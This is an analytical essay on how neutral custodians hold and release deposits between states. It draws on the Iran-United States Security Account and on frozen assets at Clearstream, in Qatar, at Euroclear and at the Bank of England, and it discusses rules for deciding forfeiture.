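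These procedures are designed for contributors who want their money spent. Contributors may disagree about which project should receive it, but they don't want it back. A depositor accused of breach will fight hard to stop the payment, and the Bank has very little experience with that kind of dispute.

The World Bank does sometimes return money to donors. Refunds to all donors came to $127 million in the year to June 2025, against $41.4 billion of new contributions. Most of this was left over from finished projects, and some repaid loans that governments had made to the funds. The Bank also keeps money in accounts for individual donors. At the end of that year, for example, it held $17 million in a refund account for Australia and $22 million in one for Canada's aid agency. The Bank can clearly track whose money is whose, but nobody was contesting these sums.

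The standard contracts would also need rewriting. The glossary in the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)* lists a "conditional contribution", which in an aid fund means that a donor will pay only if certain conditions are met. A deposit needs a release rule, which sets the conditions for paying the money out. The World Bank explains that the rules for the Pandemic Fund, another intermediary fund, require separate ledgers for the fund as a whole. A fund with ten depositors would need a separate ledger for each depositor.

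A closer precedent is in the Bank's own Articles. A country that leaves the Bank is entitled to payment for its shares, but must wait at least six months. The Bank may withhold the payment while the country still owes it money, and may use it to cover the debt. Members' paid-in capital was $22.9 billion in June 2025, according to the World Bank's *IBRD Information Statement FY25*. So every member already has money at the Bank that it could lose by leaving with its debts unpaid. However, this rule secures repayment and does not penalize leaving. The Bank would also be collecting for itself, which is easier than taking one member's money to pay another.

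Votes on the Bank's board are weighted by shareholding. The United States has the largest share, about 16 per cent. It cannot alone block an ordinary decision, such as creating a fund, but it can block any change to the Articles. By custom, the Bank's president has been an American. A deposit fund could give each member an equal vote on its own committee, as the Ukraine fund does, but the Bank's directors would still have to approve the fund and the Bank's role in it.

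The United States has continued to support the World Bank. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* reports that the country has left more than 60 international organisations since 2025 but has been more favourable to the Bank, and that the Treasury Secretary welcomed the Bank's decision to phase out its main lending to China. American support protects the Bank's finances but makes the Bank less attractive to America's rivals. If China placed a deposit there, it would have to judge whether treaty immunities would hold in a serious crisis at an institution a few streets from the US Treasury.

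## The case that no custodian is safe from a great power

China's doubts about a bank near the US Treasury also apply to other custodians. The Dutch treaties and the BIS's protocols stop courts and creditors from seizing a deposit, but sceptics of neutral custody point out that a great power can block a payment without seizing the deposit if it controls the currency, the payment system or the custodian's licence.

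In the river example, suppose a Swiss bank holds the upstream state's $100 million, and the arbitrators certify that the downstream neighbour should have it. The Swiss bank's dollars are a balance at a bank in New York. To pay, it asks the New York bank to transfer $100 million to the neighbour's bank, which probably also has an account in New York. The American government can forbid this transfer, even if the river is in Central Asia and the dispute doesn't involve the United States.

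Securities have a similar weakness. A bond is now an entry in a depository's records, and its owner can sell it only if the depository changes the entry. The depository obeys the government of the country where it operates. A custodian's own government can also put it out of business by revoking its licence, and a foreign government can threaten it almost as effectively. The United States, for example, can bar foreign banks from holding accounts at American ones. Few international banks could survive that, so most obey American sanctions without being threatened.

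### Iranian bonds at Clearstream

Clearstream is a Luxembourg company that holds securities for banks and central banks. In late 2007 Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, had an account there with interests in 26 corporate and government bonds with a total nominal value of $2.813 billion. Bank Markazi dealt only with Clearstream in Luxembourg, but American depositories kept the bonds. Clearstream held its interest in them through an account at a New York financial institution. This was an omnibus account, which pools many customers' securities under the intermediary's name.

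Clearstream saw the danger, and in October 2007 its board decided to close its Iranian accounts, but the customers struggled to sell their holdings or find another custodian. In February 2008 Bank Markazi moved the 26 bond holdings to an account that a European commercial bank had opened at Clearstream the month before. The bonds stayed in the United States, and the European bank paid nothing for them because it was only holding them for Iran. The *Settlement Agreement* between Clearstream and OFAC, the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, describes Iran's interest as "buried one layer deeper in the custodian chain".

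The extra layer did not protect them for long. Relatives of Americans killed in the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut had won a judgment of more than $2 billion against Iran. In June 2008 they persuaded a New York court to restrain the money in Clearstream's account. American law still protected a foreign central bank's own property, so in 2012 Congress passed a statute that lifted this protection for the assets in this one lawsuit, identified by docket number. The Supreme Court upheld the statute by six votes to two in April 2016. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that Congress had in effect decided the case itself. The claimants won about $1.75 billion.

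Clearstream also paid OFAC $151.9 million in a 2014 settlement, without admitting or denying that it had broken American law by exporting services from the United States to Iran. A Luxembourg custodian that had followed its customer's instructions therefore paid a third country more than 5 per cent of the bonds' nominal value.

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under their 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce. In March 2023 the court held, by ten votes to five, that it had no jurisdiction over Bank Markazi's claims, because the treaty protected "companies" and a central bank is not one when it invests a state's reserves. The court did find that the United States owed compensation for its treatment of Iranian companies, but by then the United States had withdrawn from the treaty.

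This is the sceptics' strongest case, because the money changed hands. It depended on two weaknesses that the founders of a deposit could avoid and that the Security Account does not have. Bank Markazi relied on a commercial treaty that did not mention its reserves, and it left the bonds in the country most likely to want them.

Keeping money outside the United States seems to help. The same claimants pursued about $1.7 billion more in Iranian money that Clearstream held in Luxembourg. A New York judge ordered Clearstream to hand it over in 2023, but an appeals court set the order aside the following year. Even so, Iran had spent more than a decade in litigation over money that was never held in an American bank.

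### Iranian oil money in Qatar

South Korean refiners used to buy Iranian oil, and from 2019 American sanctions kept about $6 billion of the proceeds in Korean banks. In September 2023 the United States let the money go to Qatar as part of an exchange of five American prisoners for five Iranians, and issued a waiver so that the banks handling the transfer would not fear sanctions. The money was converted to euros on the way and went into Iranian accounts at two banks in Doha. Iran could spend it only on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, under American supervision.

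The five American prisoners left Iran on 18 September. On 7 October Hamas attacked Israel, and within a week American officials were telling members of Congress that Qatar had agreed not to let Iran use the money. The United States and Qatar stopped the payments through a private understanding, without a court ruling. Iran had already released the prisoners, so it had nothing left to withhold in return.

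Qatar had good reasons to cooperate. It hosts the largest American air base in the region, pegs its currency to the dollar, and has banks that depend on American banks. Although the money was held in euros in a third country, the United States could still prevent its use with a few conversations.

The money became an issue again in June 2026, when Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war in the region. Xinhua's *Iran's president says 6-bln-USD frozen funds in Qatar to be released* (2026) dates the signing to 18 June and says the two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. On 29 June Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, put Iran's frozen assets in Qatar at $12 billion, twice the sum moved there in 2023. He said half would return to Iran and that his government was working on the rest.

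The Americans described the arrangement as pay for performance, with Iran receiving money as it kept its promises. According to Subash's *Iran claims $6 Billion of frozen resources to be released from Qatar* (2026), they denied that any frozen assets had yet been released. Naharnet's *Iran president says $6B in frozen assets in Qatar to be released* (2026) describes Pezeshkian's remark as an apparent attempt to sell the interim deal at home after a weekend of attacks across the Gulf. It is unclear how much Iran has received since then.

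Both descriptions could be sincere. Iran's president was talking about two instalments of a fixed size, while the Americans were talking about a condition that Iran had to meet first. Unless a third party certifies that Iran has met the condition, the government that can stop the payment also decides whether Iran has earned it.

### Russian reserves at Euroclear

Euroclear, based in Brussels, does much the same work as Clearstream. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned transactions with the Russian central bank's reserves. Euroclear held most of the reserves that governments had immobilised. It could no longer pay Russia when bonds in those reserves matured, so the cash accumulated on its own balance sheet. By the end of June 2026, sanctioned Russian assets made up €202 billion of Euroclear Bank's €241 billion balance sheet, according to Euroclear's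 *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). The Russian total had reached €204 billion by the end of September.

Euroclear reinvests the cash, and Russia does not get the income. The EU's position is that Euroclear owes Russia only the cash itself. Under EU rules, most of the profit from the central bank's cash goes to support Ukraine (Euroclear, *Results for the first quarter ending 31 March 2026*, 2026). The assets earned €1.13 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Ukraine's share was €744 million, Belgium took about €270 million in tax and Euroclear set aside €65 million, according to Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark*.

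*Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов*, a report by Мамаев (2026) for the Russian news service Vesti, put the interest at €3.6 billion over the first nine months of 2026. The European Commission had by then received about €8 billion since 2024. The host state and the custodian therefore both earn something from the freeze, an awkward incentive for anyone who is supposed to be neutral. In 1982 the Tribunal had to decide what to do with the interest on the Security Account, and it kept the money in a separate account for Iran's eventual benefit. A deposit agreement that doesn't say who gets the interest would invite the same outcome as in the EU, where parties other than the depositor benefit from it.

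In 2025 the Commission wanted to go further and lend Ukraine the cash itself, which Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, resisted. Belgium feared having to cover a sum equal to about a third of its annual output if a court or a peace settlement later required Euroclear to return the money. De Wever wanted the other member states to share the whole legal and financial risk and to guarantee immediate cash if Euroclear had to pay Russia. He also wanted the other countries that held Russian assets to take part.

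The guarantees were more than the other governments would accept. In December 2025, EU leaders dropped the plan and agreed to raise €90 billion through a joint loan instead. Belga's *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls* reports that Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, welcomed the decision. The leaders also made the freeze indefinite that month. Until then, the member states had to renew it unanimously every six months, so a single government could have ended it.

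Russia's central bank fought back in 2025 by suing Euroclear in Moscow for about €200 billion. A Russian judgment is of little use in Brussels, but courts in other countries where Euroclear has assets might enforce one. On 23 July 2026 the EU changed its sanctions rules so that European courts can forbid claimants to enforce Russian judgments outside the EU, according to Kommersant's *Echos* (2026). The central bank suspects the EU wrote the change to help Euroclear. In November its lawyers complained of "miraculous changes" and asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to seize documents from Euroclear's headquarters, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026).

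The money could still be used. On 13 November Urbain warned that moving the assets, about €185 billion, to another body could bankrupt Euroclear, according to Moskva 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026). Euroclear would presumably still owe Russia the money but no longer have the assets to pay it. Euroclear also said that international investors had begun to doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law, according to Vedomosti's *Euroclear предупредил об угрозе оттока инвестиций из Европы из-за активов РФ* (2026). Euroclear has an obvious interest in this argument, but fear of liability did stop the 2025 plan.

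The freeze is about as bad for a depositor as the sceptics claim. The EU stopped all payments by regulation, kept most of the income and removed the date on which the freeze might have lapsed. It has been much more cautious about the principal, even though the owner is a state that invaded its neighbour.

### Venezuelan gold at the Bank of England

Britain was able to keep Venezuela from its gold without a sanctions order. Venezuela's central bank held about 31 tonnes at the Bank of England under an ordinary custody arrangement. Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in the May 2018 presidential election, which the British government considered deeply flawed. In February 2019 Britain recognised the opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as interim president instead. Maduro and Guaidó each appointed a board to run the central bank, and both boards claimed the right to give orders about the gold.

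The Bank of England risked having to replace the gold if it obeyed the wrong board. Deutsche Bank had a similar problem with a further sum of about $120 million, the proceeds of a gold swap. In May 2019 it asked an English court to appoint receivers and transferred the money to them, according to the judgment in *Deutsche Bank AG (London Branch) v Central Bank of Venezuela*. A year later the Maduro board sued the Bank of England for refusing its instructions.

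British courts follow a "one voice principle", under which judges must accept the government's statement about who is a foreign head of state. In *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that this principle bound it to treat Guaidó as president, regardless of who actually governed Venezuela. It also would not question his appointments to the central bank unless the Venezuelan supreme court's rulings against them deserved recognition in Britain. Lower courts later refused to recognise those rulings, partly because the Venezuelan judges had assumed that Guaidó was not president.

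Guaidó's interim government disbanded in January 2023, and Britain stopped recognising him without recognising Maduro. The Court of Appeal ruled that the change in recognition applied only to the future, so Guaidó's earlier appointments still counted. It sent the case back to the Commercial Court to decide what should happen next, according to the law firm Linklaters' commentary *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency*.

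The gold was still in London in late 2026, even though the United States had captured Maduro in January and his former vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, now led an interim government. In September that government and the opposition were reportedly close to a deal to move the gold to the New York Fed. Under the deal, the government would gain legal control of the gold and could borrow against it, including for reconstruction after the June earthquakes, but could not sell it immediately. The Bank of England said it could do nothing until a British court ruled on who had authority over the account, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*.

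In October Rodríguez told the Bank "enough with the excuses" and ordered officials to begin formal steps to recover the gold, according to De La Cruz's *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves* (2026). Venezuela still needed a court order at the end of November, as reported in Cedar News' *Venezuela's 31 tonnes of gold are worth over $4 billion* (2026).

The British foreign office's statement about Guaidó largely decided who could give orders about the gold, even though the office is, as it has maintained, not a party to the case and the courts and the Bank of England are independent of it. American pressure may have played a part too. John Bolton, the American national security adviser at the time, wrote in a 2020 memoir that the British foreign secretary had been glad to help with steps such as freezing the gold.

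An escrow would be less exposed to this problem while the depositor's promise is in force, but the problem returns when the agreement ends and the custodian has to give the money back. If two governments then claim to be the depositor and the agreement doesn't say who decides between them, the host state's foreign ministry probably will.

### What the cases prove about an agreed deposit

Defenders of neutral custody can reasonably reply that a depositor would have a promise about its money in a treaty that the great power itself had signed. A state that keeps reserves abroad for convenience has no such promise from other governments. On this view, the four cases and the Afghan reserves that the United States froze in 2021 are evidence only about money without that protection.

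| Money | Where it was | Legal basis for stopping or taking it | Had both sides agreed to this custody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian bonds | Clearstream, through New York | American court orders and a 2012 statute | No |
| Iranian oil money | Two banks in Qatar | None published; the United States and Qatar reached an understanding | Yes |
| Russian reserves | Euroclear in Brussels | EU sanctions | No |
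| Venezuelan gold | Bank of England | British recognition of Guaidó, followed by litigation | No |

The Security Account supports the reply, since no government or creditor has seized it in 45 years. The families who traced Iran's bonds through Clearstream and an intermediary bank had good reason to want another half a billion dollars of Iranian money, but treaty immunity and a location outside the United States seem to have put the account beyond their reach.

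But the Dutch account has never been tested by an American government that wanted to stop a payment, because the money goes to American claimants. The test will be harder when the account closes and the depositary has to send the remaining dollars to Iran's central bank, since American banks would need permission to handle the transfer.

The Qatar case also weakens the defenders' argument. Iran and the United States both accepted the custodian and the rules for spending the money, much as they would for a deposit. But they did not give the custodian a binding duty to pay or create a tribunal that could order payment. The United States therefore defied no judgment when it changed its mind, and Qatar could cite no legal obligation when it was asked to help. The case suggests that consent offers little protection unless the custodian owes both sides a binding duty.

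A treaty makes a freeze harder to justify but can't rule one out. In American courts, a later Act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and the 2012 statute shows that Congress will change the rules for a single set of assets if the cause is popular enough. A sanctions licence gives even less protection, because a custodian that relied on one to return a deposit could lose the licence as suddenly as the American claimants lost theirs in 1981.

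In all four cases, powerful governments blocked someone else's money. None of them involved a great power that had posted the deposit itself and lost it in a tribunal's ruling. A government in that position would want to block payment to the beneficiaries, and it would have the same tools for doing so. If the United States had posted $10 billion in dollars, it could forbid its banks to carry out the transfer, and the money would stay with the custodian despite the beneficiaries' award.

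It would at least be clear who was responsible for such a freeze. A great power that blocked an agreed payment would publicly break its word to every member of the agreement over a fixed sum. Some governments would do it anyway, but the EU's hesitation over the Russian principal suggests that legal liability and the opinion of other investors can restrain a powerful bloc even when its own voters have little sympathy for the owner.

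### Dollars, euros, gold or a basket

The owner lost the use of the assets in all four cases, which involved dollars, euros and gold. Changing the currency mainly changes which government can most easily stop the payment. The United States controls dollar settlement, and the EU controls euro settlement. Holding euros didn't help Iran in Qatar, where the United States could pressure the custodian's government directly.

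The choice of currency can still matter. A sensible rule would be to hold each deposit in a currency that neither the depositor nor any beneficiary issues. For Iran and the United States, euros would fit this rule better than dollars. The Dutch central bank paid Iran in euros in 2016, and paying in cash avoided any further transfer between banks.

The rule fails in an agreement with many large members. If the United States, China, Japan, Britain and the main eurozone states all belonged, members would issue every major currency. Gold has no issuer, and a custodian can transfer it between two accounts in the same vault without involving another bank. But the vault has to be in some country, and that country can stop the gold from leaving, as happened with Venezuela's gold.

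The price of gold also varies widely. The Venezuelan gold was worth about $1.95 billion at the time of the Supreme Court case and more than $4 billion in November 2026. If the price doubled, the depositor would have twice as much at risk as it had agreed to, and if it halved, the beneficiaries would have half the security. The agreement could set the deposit in ounces, leaving its value to vary, or in dollars, with the amount of gold adjusted periodically. Gold also earns no interest, so the members would have to find another way to pay the custodian. At the November price, a $50 billion deposit would take nearly 400 tonnes.

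A basket of currencies would limit what any one government could freeze. If the founders split a deposit equally among four currencies, and each issuer has an independent 5 per cent chance of freezing its share, the chance that at least one share freezes is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single currency. But the chance of losing access to the whole deposit falls from 1 in 20 to 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. The average amount frozen is the same in both cases. The basket replaces a small risk of losing everything with a larger risk of losing a quarter, which is a good exchange for a deposit meant mainly to deter.

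The governments that issue the major currencies do not act independently, though. In 2022 the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan all froze Russian reserves within days of one another. A basket of their four currencies would have given Russia almost no protection. Russia kept its renminbi and the gold in its own vaults. Gold that a state holds itself cannot serve as a deposit, but a basket could include renminbi and gold held in a third country.

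If China and the United States were both members, each could block the share of such a basket held in its own currency, but the rest would remain available. The founders would need to divide the basket among several banks as well as several currencies. If a single bank held all of it, that bank's government could freeze the whole basket, and the United States could threaten to cut the bank off from the dollar unless it also stopped payments in the other currencies.

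## Who decides that a deposit is lost

Dividing a deposit among several banks may keep it out of any one government's reach, but each bank still needs a valid order before it can pay. Custodians have taken these orders from different sources. The Dutch depositary pays after a tribunal's award, the BIS paid the Lockerbie families when governments lifted their sanctions, and the World Bank, as limited trustee, transfers money after a committee votes. The founders could also require the two sides to order payment jointly.

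Any of these release rules works if the depositor admits its breach. In the river example, suppose instead that the upstream state builds a low weir with a sluice gate, denies that the weir is a dam, and wants its $100 million back.

### Joint instruction by both sides

Joint instruction is the easiest rule for a custodian, which pays when the depositor and the beneficiary send it the same order and never has to judge anything. But the upstream state won't sign away $100 million over a weir it considers harmless, so the money stays with the custodian. When the ten years are up, the neighbour can also refuse to sign for the deposit's return, even if nobody has built anything. The two will probably split the money, with the smaller share going to whichever government needs cash sooner.

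A rule like this has governed the interest on the Security Account since 1982, except when Iran uses the interest to refill the account. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal said this outcome essentially froze the situation. The vote was five to four, according to *The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (Seifi 1990), a doctoral thesis by a former member of Iran's judiciary. The Tribunal's president, Gunnar Lagergren, was in the minority. He would have sent half the interest to Iran as it accrued and added the other half to the security, with no further agreement needed.

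Dollar Account No. 2 had a better version of the joint-instruction rule, since either bank could go to arbitration after 30 days without agreement. Joint instruction can work with a deadline and arbitration, because the depositor gains only a little time by refusing to sign.

### A certificate from a third party

When an outsider issues the certificate, the depositor has no veto. This worked for the hostages because their departure was easy to check. In the weir dispute, the upstream state would call the certifier biased, and a rule that requires only a certificate provides no hearing where that charge could be answered. If the certifier is a government, it also has to consider its relations with both sides, and may find it easiest to certify nothing.

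The founders can make it easier to decide whether a deposit is lost by defining the breach as something measurable, such as building any structure that raises the river by more than two metres. The upstream state could then build one that raises it by 1.9 metres and keep its deposit. The neighbour would be annoyed, but both states would know beforehand what the deposit covered. Certificates suit a promise to give twelve months' notice of withdrawal, because it is easy to check whether a dated letter exists. They are much less suitable for a promise not to misuse shared knowledge.

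### An award by a tribunal

A tribunal can hear both sides, interpret a vague promise and reach a decision even if the depositor stays away. The depositor can then deny that the award is valid. In August 1983 Shafie Shafeiei, one of Iran's arbitrators, filed a statement accusing two colleagues of illegally issuing four "so-called" awards that he had not signed (Shafeiei 1983, *Reason for Absence of Signature of Mr. Shafie Shafeiei*).

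Iran also challenged some awards in the Dutch courts and tried to persuade the Algerian central bank not to forward the payment orders for them. Seifi reports that this apparently delayed the payments for some months, but the claimants got their money. The Algerian central bank also held up payments for about three months after the five-to-four decision on interest, until it was satisfied that the vote was proper. So Iran's lawyers exaggerated a little when they later told the Tribunal that the account had paid every award immediately.

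The Technical Agreement gave the Algerian central bank little excuse for these delays. The escrow agent must order payment "promptly" once the Tribunal's president notifies it of an award, and it may rely on any award it reasonably believes is genuine. Seifi concludes that the agent can check whether the notice is authentic, but probably not whether the arbitrators followed their own rules. A new agreement could replace "promptly" with a deadline in days that the depositor's objections would not extend.

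A depositor can also influence an award through the arbitrators it appoints. Most private claims went to a chamber of one Iranian, one American and one neutral arbitrator, two of whom had to agree. The governments' appointees often voted along national lines, so the neutral arbitrator had to win one of them over. Richard Mosk, an American arbitrator, wrote in one case that he joined a compromise because a claim heard almost a year earlier would otherwise have remained undecided. In another case, the Iranian member dissented when the chamber granted part of a claim in March 1983, and the American member dissented when it dismissed the rest that December.

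Such bargaining is tolerable when the question is how much a depositor owes. If one arbitrator thinks the answer is $10 million and another thinks it is nothing, they may settle on $6 million. A forfeiture clause with a fixed sum leaves no middle ground, so arbitrators who disagree may put off deciding. A panel that decides forfeiture should therefore have enough neutral members to form a majority by themselves, such as three out of five.

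Seifi also proposed a limited right to challenge awards before a separate body, perhaps of three or five neutral arbitrators who had not decided the original case. One objection in the thesis is that the Security Account deprived Iran of the usual chance to bargain over whether to pay. The American claimants presumably saw that as the account's main advantage. But a mistaken forfeiture would be hard to undo once the beneficiary had spent the money, so a short review before payment seems reasonable.

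### Settlements and the risk of collusion

A tribunal rule also has to cover cases where the two sides agree. Sperry was one of many claimants that settled with Iran and had the Tribunal record the deal as an award, so that the Security Account would pay it. By 1 May 1984, 91 awards had led to payments totalling $197 million to American claimants. Settlements accounted for 63 of those awards and $163 million of the money, according to *Practical Aspects of Arbitrating Claims Before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* by Selby and Stewart, who both worked on the claims for the US government.

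The danger was that the two sides would collude to take money from the account. Suppose an Iranian ministry owed an American company $2 million and also wanted $5 million of new machinery. They could "settle" for $7 million, and the Security Account would pay for the machinery as well as the debt. Or the company could secretly return the extra $5 million to Iran. Either way, Iran would regain the use of money set aside for other claimants. The duty to refill the account offered only partial protection. The account opened with twice its minimum balance, so Iran could have spent the first $500 million on such deals before it had to put anything back.

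On 14 May 1982 the Tribunal decided how closely it would examine settlements. According to *ITT Industries, Inc. v. The Islamic Republic of Iran* (1983), a case note published by the American Society of International Law, the arbitrators would look into their jurisdiction as far as they thought necessary, but would not ask whether the settlement amount was reasonable. They could refuse to record a settlement that did not seem appropriate within the framework of the Accords.

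Selby and Stewart explain that, in practice, a claimant had to offer some proof of American nationality, though less than in a contested case. The Tribunal would not let the account pay for anything outside the original claim, so a ministry that wanted new goods had to use other funds. If the claimant owed Iran money, such as unpaid tax, the parties had to subtract it first so that no money from the account went back to Iran.

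These checks would have caught the machinery if the paperwork was honest, but not a real $2 million claim that the parties had inflated to $7 million, because the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not review amounts. Its examination could also be brief, at least on paper. When National Airmotive, an American company, settled with Iran Aircraft Industries for $553,894.24, the Tribunal took one sentence to say that it had satisfied itself of its jurisdiction and that the settlement met its standards.

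The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal relaxed the test when the two governments settled. In 1990 they settled the small claims for a lump sum of $105 million, all of it paid from the Security Account. The settlement included some claims that nobody had brought before the Tribunal. The Tribunal's *Award on Agreed Terms* (1990) reasoned that both governments had asked for the payment and had therefore waived any objection to it.

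That reasoning is sound for two governments but would be dangerous for seven. A member accused of breach could admit the breach to one friendly beneficiary, hand over its whole deposit and get the money back later as a cheap loan, leaving nothing in the account for the other five. An agreement with several beneficiaries should either require all of them to approve a settlement or fix each one's share in advance.

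A depositor can also settle to avoid a ruling. After ITT Industries settled with Iran, the American arbitrator George Aldrich published his opinion on the case because he suspected that Iran had settled partly to keep his views out of an award. A state that denies a breach might pay generously to keep the question undecided, particularly if a ruling against it would help other claimants.

### A vote of the members: the euro area's deposits

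The members of an agreement can also decide for themselves, as the euro area's governments do when one of them breaks the rules on budget deficits. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) lets the EU take a deposit from such a state and turn it into a fine. There are three steps:

1. If the Council, where national ministers vote, finds that a state has failed to act on a warning about its budget, the state has to lodge a deposit that earns interest.
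2. If the Council then finds that the state has an excessive deficit, the deposit stops earning interest. A state can start at this step if the European Commission identifies particularly serious non-compliance.
3. If the Council finds that the state has not taken effective action to correct the deficit, the deposit becomes a fine.

The sum at each step is 0.2 per cent of the state's GDP in the previous year, or €2 billion for an economy of €1 trillion. The same money moves through all three steps, so the state does not pay three times. The state gets the deposit back if it corrects the problem in time. Interest from the second step and any fines go to the euro area's rescue fund.

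After each finding, the Commission has 20 days to recommend the penalty. The Council then has ten days to reject the recommendation by a qualified majority, which takes account of both the number of states and their populations. If it doesn't, the law treats the Council as having adopted the penalty. Under this *reverse majority* rule, governments that want to spare another state have to organise a large vote against the penalty, while those that would rather not take a position can let it stand by staying silent. The rule applies only once the Council has found the state at fault.

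The Commission both holds the deposits and recommends the penalties. It can recommend a smaller penalty or none if the state has asked for leniency or, at the second and third steps, if economic circumstances are exceptional.

Spain and Portugal benefited from that power. On 12 July 2016 the Council found that neither had taken effective action on its deficit. This legally obliged the Commission to propose fines, according to the European Commission's own *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016), but on 27 July the Commission recommended cancelling them. Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner for economic affairs, said a rigid approach would be "counterproductive and punitive", according to EU Reporter. In August the Council agreed to fines of zero and set new deadlines, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016). The Council's formal decision on Portugal, *Council Implementing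 Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017), is still titled a decision "on imposing a fine".

The reverse majority had no effect here because the Commission had not recommended a penalty for governments to vote down. The rule makes it harder for governments to protect one another, but it leaves much of the decision to whoever recommends the penalty. The Commission also has to work with the governments it would be fining.

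No euro-area government appears ever to have lodged one of these deposits or paid a fine for its deficit, although the drafters intended sanctions to be common. A companion regulation on wider economic imbalances set its own deposits and fines at 0.1 per cent of GDP. According to its preamble, reproduced by Lexploria, sanctions should be "the rule and not the exception".

The EU has been more willing to punish false figures. In 2015 the Council fined Spain about €19 million because officials had misreported health spending in the Valencia region. The fine was far below the cap of 0.2 per cent of GDP set by the 2011 rules. Investigators could also check whether the figures were false, whereas "effective action" on a deficit is a matter of judgment.

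The EU's 2024 reform of its budget rules reduced the fine for failing to act on a deficit from 0.2 per cent of GDP to at most 0.05 per cent every six months. The fine accumulates until the state acts, so at the maximum rate it takes two years to reach the old level. Ministers may find a smaller fine easier to impose on a colleague's country, but they do not appear to have tried to impose one yet.

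### Seven members, one accused

Suppose seven states have each posted a deposit, and one of them is accused of a breach and denies it. Each state has one vote, and the voting thresholds count every state entitled to vote, including those that abstain. The number of allies the accused state needs depends on the voting rule and on whether it can vote in its own case.

| Rule | Votes to forfeit if the accused cannot vote | Allies it needs | Votes to forfeit if the accused can vote | Allies it needs |
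|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 6 of 6 | 1 | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| Simple majority | 4 of 6 | 3 | 4 of 7 | 3 |
| Two-thirds majority | 4 of 6 | 3 | 5 of 7 | 2 |
| Reverse two-thirds majority | None, unless 4 of 6 vote to reject | 4 | None, unless 5 of 7 vote to reject | 4 |

A unanimity rule is hopeless if the accused state can vote, because it can block the decision. Unanimity is nearly hopeless even if the accused can't vote, because most states have at least one ally that would block the decision for them. With six voters, not counting the accused, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority both require four votes. A reverse rule, under which the deposit is lost unless a majority votes against forfeiture, seems to add little, because the accused needs four allies to keep its deposit instead of three.

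The rules differ more in what they require of the accused's allies. An ally can abstain under the ordinary rules, but under the reverse rule it has to vote openly to let the accused keep its money. Suppose three of the six other members think the accused is guilty, one supports the accused, and two depend on it for trade and abstain. Under an ordinary two-thirds rule, the accused keeps its deposit because only three members vote for forfeiture. Under the reverse rule, it loses the deposit because only one member votes to reject forfeiture. The reverse rule is therefore most useful against a powerful member that others are afraid to offend.

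Forfeiting a deposit unless four of the six judges vote to return it makes a guilty member more likely to lose its deposit, but also an innocent one. Suppose each judge assesses the evidence independently, is wrong one time in five, and never abstains. If four votes are needed to forfeit, an innocent member loses its deposit about 2 per cent of the time, and a guilty one keeps its deposit about 10 per cent of the time. If four votes are needed to return the deposit, an innocent member loses it about 10 per cent of the time, and a guilty one keeps it about 2 per cent of the time. If forfeiture requires all six votes, an innocent member almost never loses its deposit, but a guilty one keeps it 74 per cent of the time.

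Real governments do not vote independently, and they may care more about their alliances than about the evidence. They may also want the money. If six members share a forfeited deposit of $6 billion, each gains $1 billion from a guilty verdict. Sending forfeited money to a common fund, as the euro area does, only weakens that temptation, because the members also benefit from the fund.

These problems suggest giving the members a smaller role. If a tribunal of neutral arbitrators found a breach, the deposit would be lost unless two-thirds of the other members voted within, say, 30 days to spare the accused. The members could still show mercy when a penalty would do more harm than good, as the EU's governments thought it would in 2016. But they would have to do so openly, and no prosecutor could drop the penalty for them.

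### What would show that a rule works

The euro area's deposits may have gone unused because the threat of a penalty kept budgets in order, or because nobody was willing to impose one. The best test is to count how often the penalty followed when the responsible body found a breach. In 2016 the Council found two breaches and collected nothing, which suggests that the threat was weak.

Contested cases are better evidence about a tribunal than settlements are, because a settlement needs the depositor's cooperation. By May 1984 the Tribunal had issued 28 contested awards that led to payments to Americans, worth $34 million, and had dismissed 26 American claims. So it was willing to rule against either side. Iran's objections delayed some payments but did not stop them.

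The Tribunal had much less success in getting the winner paid when there was no custodian to carry out its decision. It sometimes ordered American companies to pay Iran, and neither the Security Account nor any other deposit covered those awards. Seifi found that most of them were still unpaid in 1990. Iran had to sue one company, Gould Marketing, in California over an award of more than $3 million.

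The most convincing evidence would be a case in which a great power denied its breach, lost and could not stop the custodian from paying on time. A case in which an accused member won and got its deposit back would be just as important. Founders cannot wait for either, but they could test their rule on small sums first. A member might lose 1 per cent of its deposit for missing a report, with the dates of the accusation, decision and payment made public. If the members will not take $1 million from a friendly government over a missing report, they are unlikely to take $100 million in a dispute over a dam.

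## What keeps a deposit full

A custodian can pay out only what the account holds, and each award it pays leaves less security for the next beneficiary. The depositor can promise to refill the account, but no deposit secures that promise. Iran made such a promise in 1981, kept it for eleven years and then stopped refilling the account. The Tribunal twice found Iran in breach, in cases brought by the United States, but there is no public sign that Iran ever restored the balance.

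### The $500 million minimum

Under paragraph 7 of the General Declaration, the main document of the Algiers Accords, the bank that holds the Security Account must tell Iran whenever the balance falls below $500 million, and Iran must "promptly make new deposits" to bring it back to that level. The duty lasts until the Tribunal's president certifies to the Algerian central bank that Iran has satisfied every award against it.

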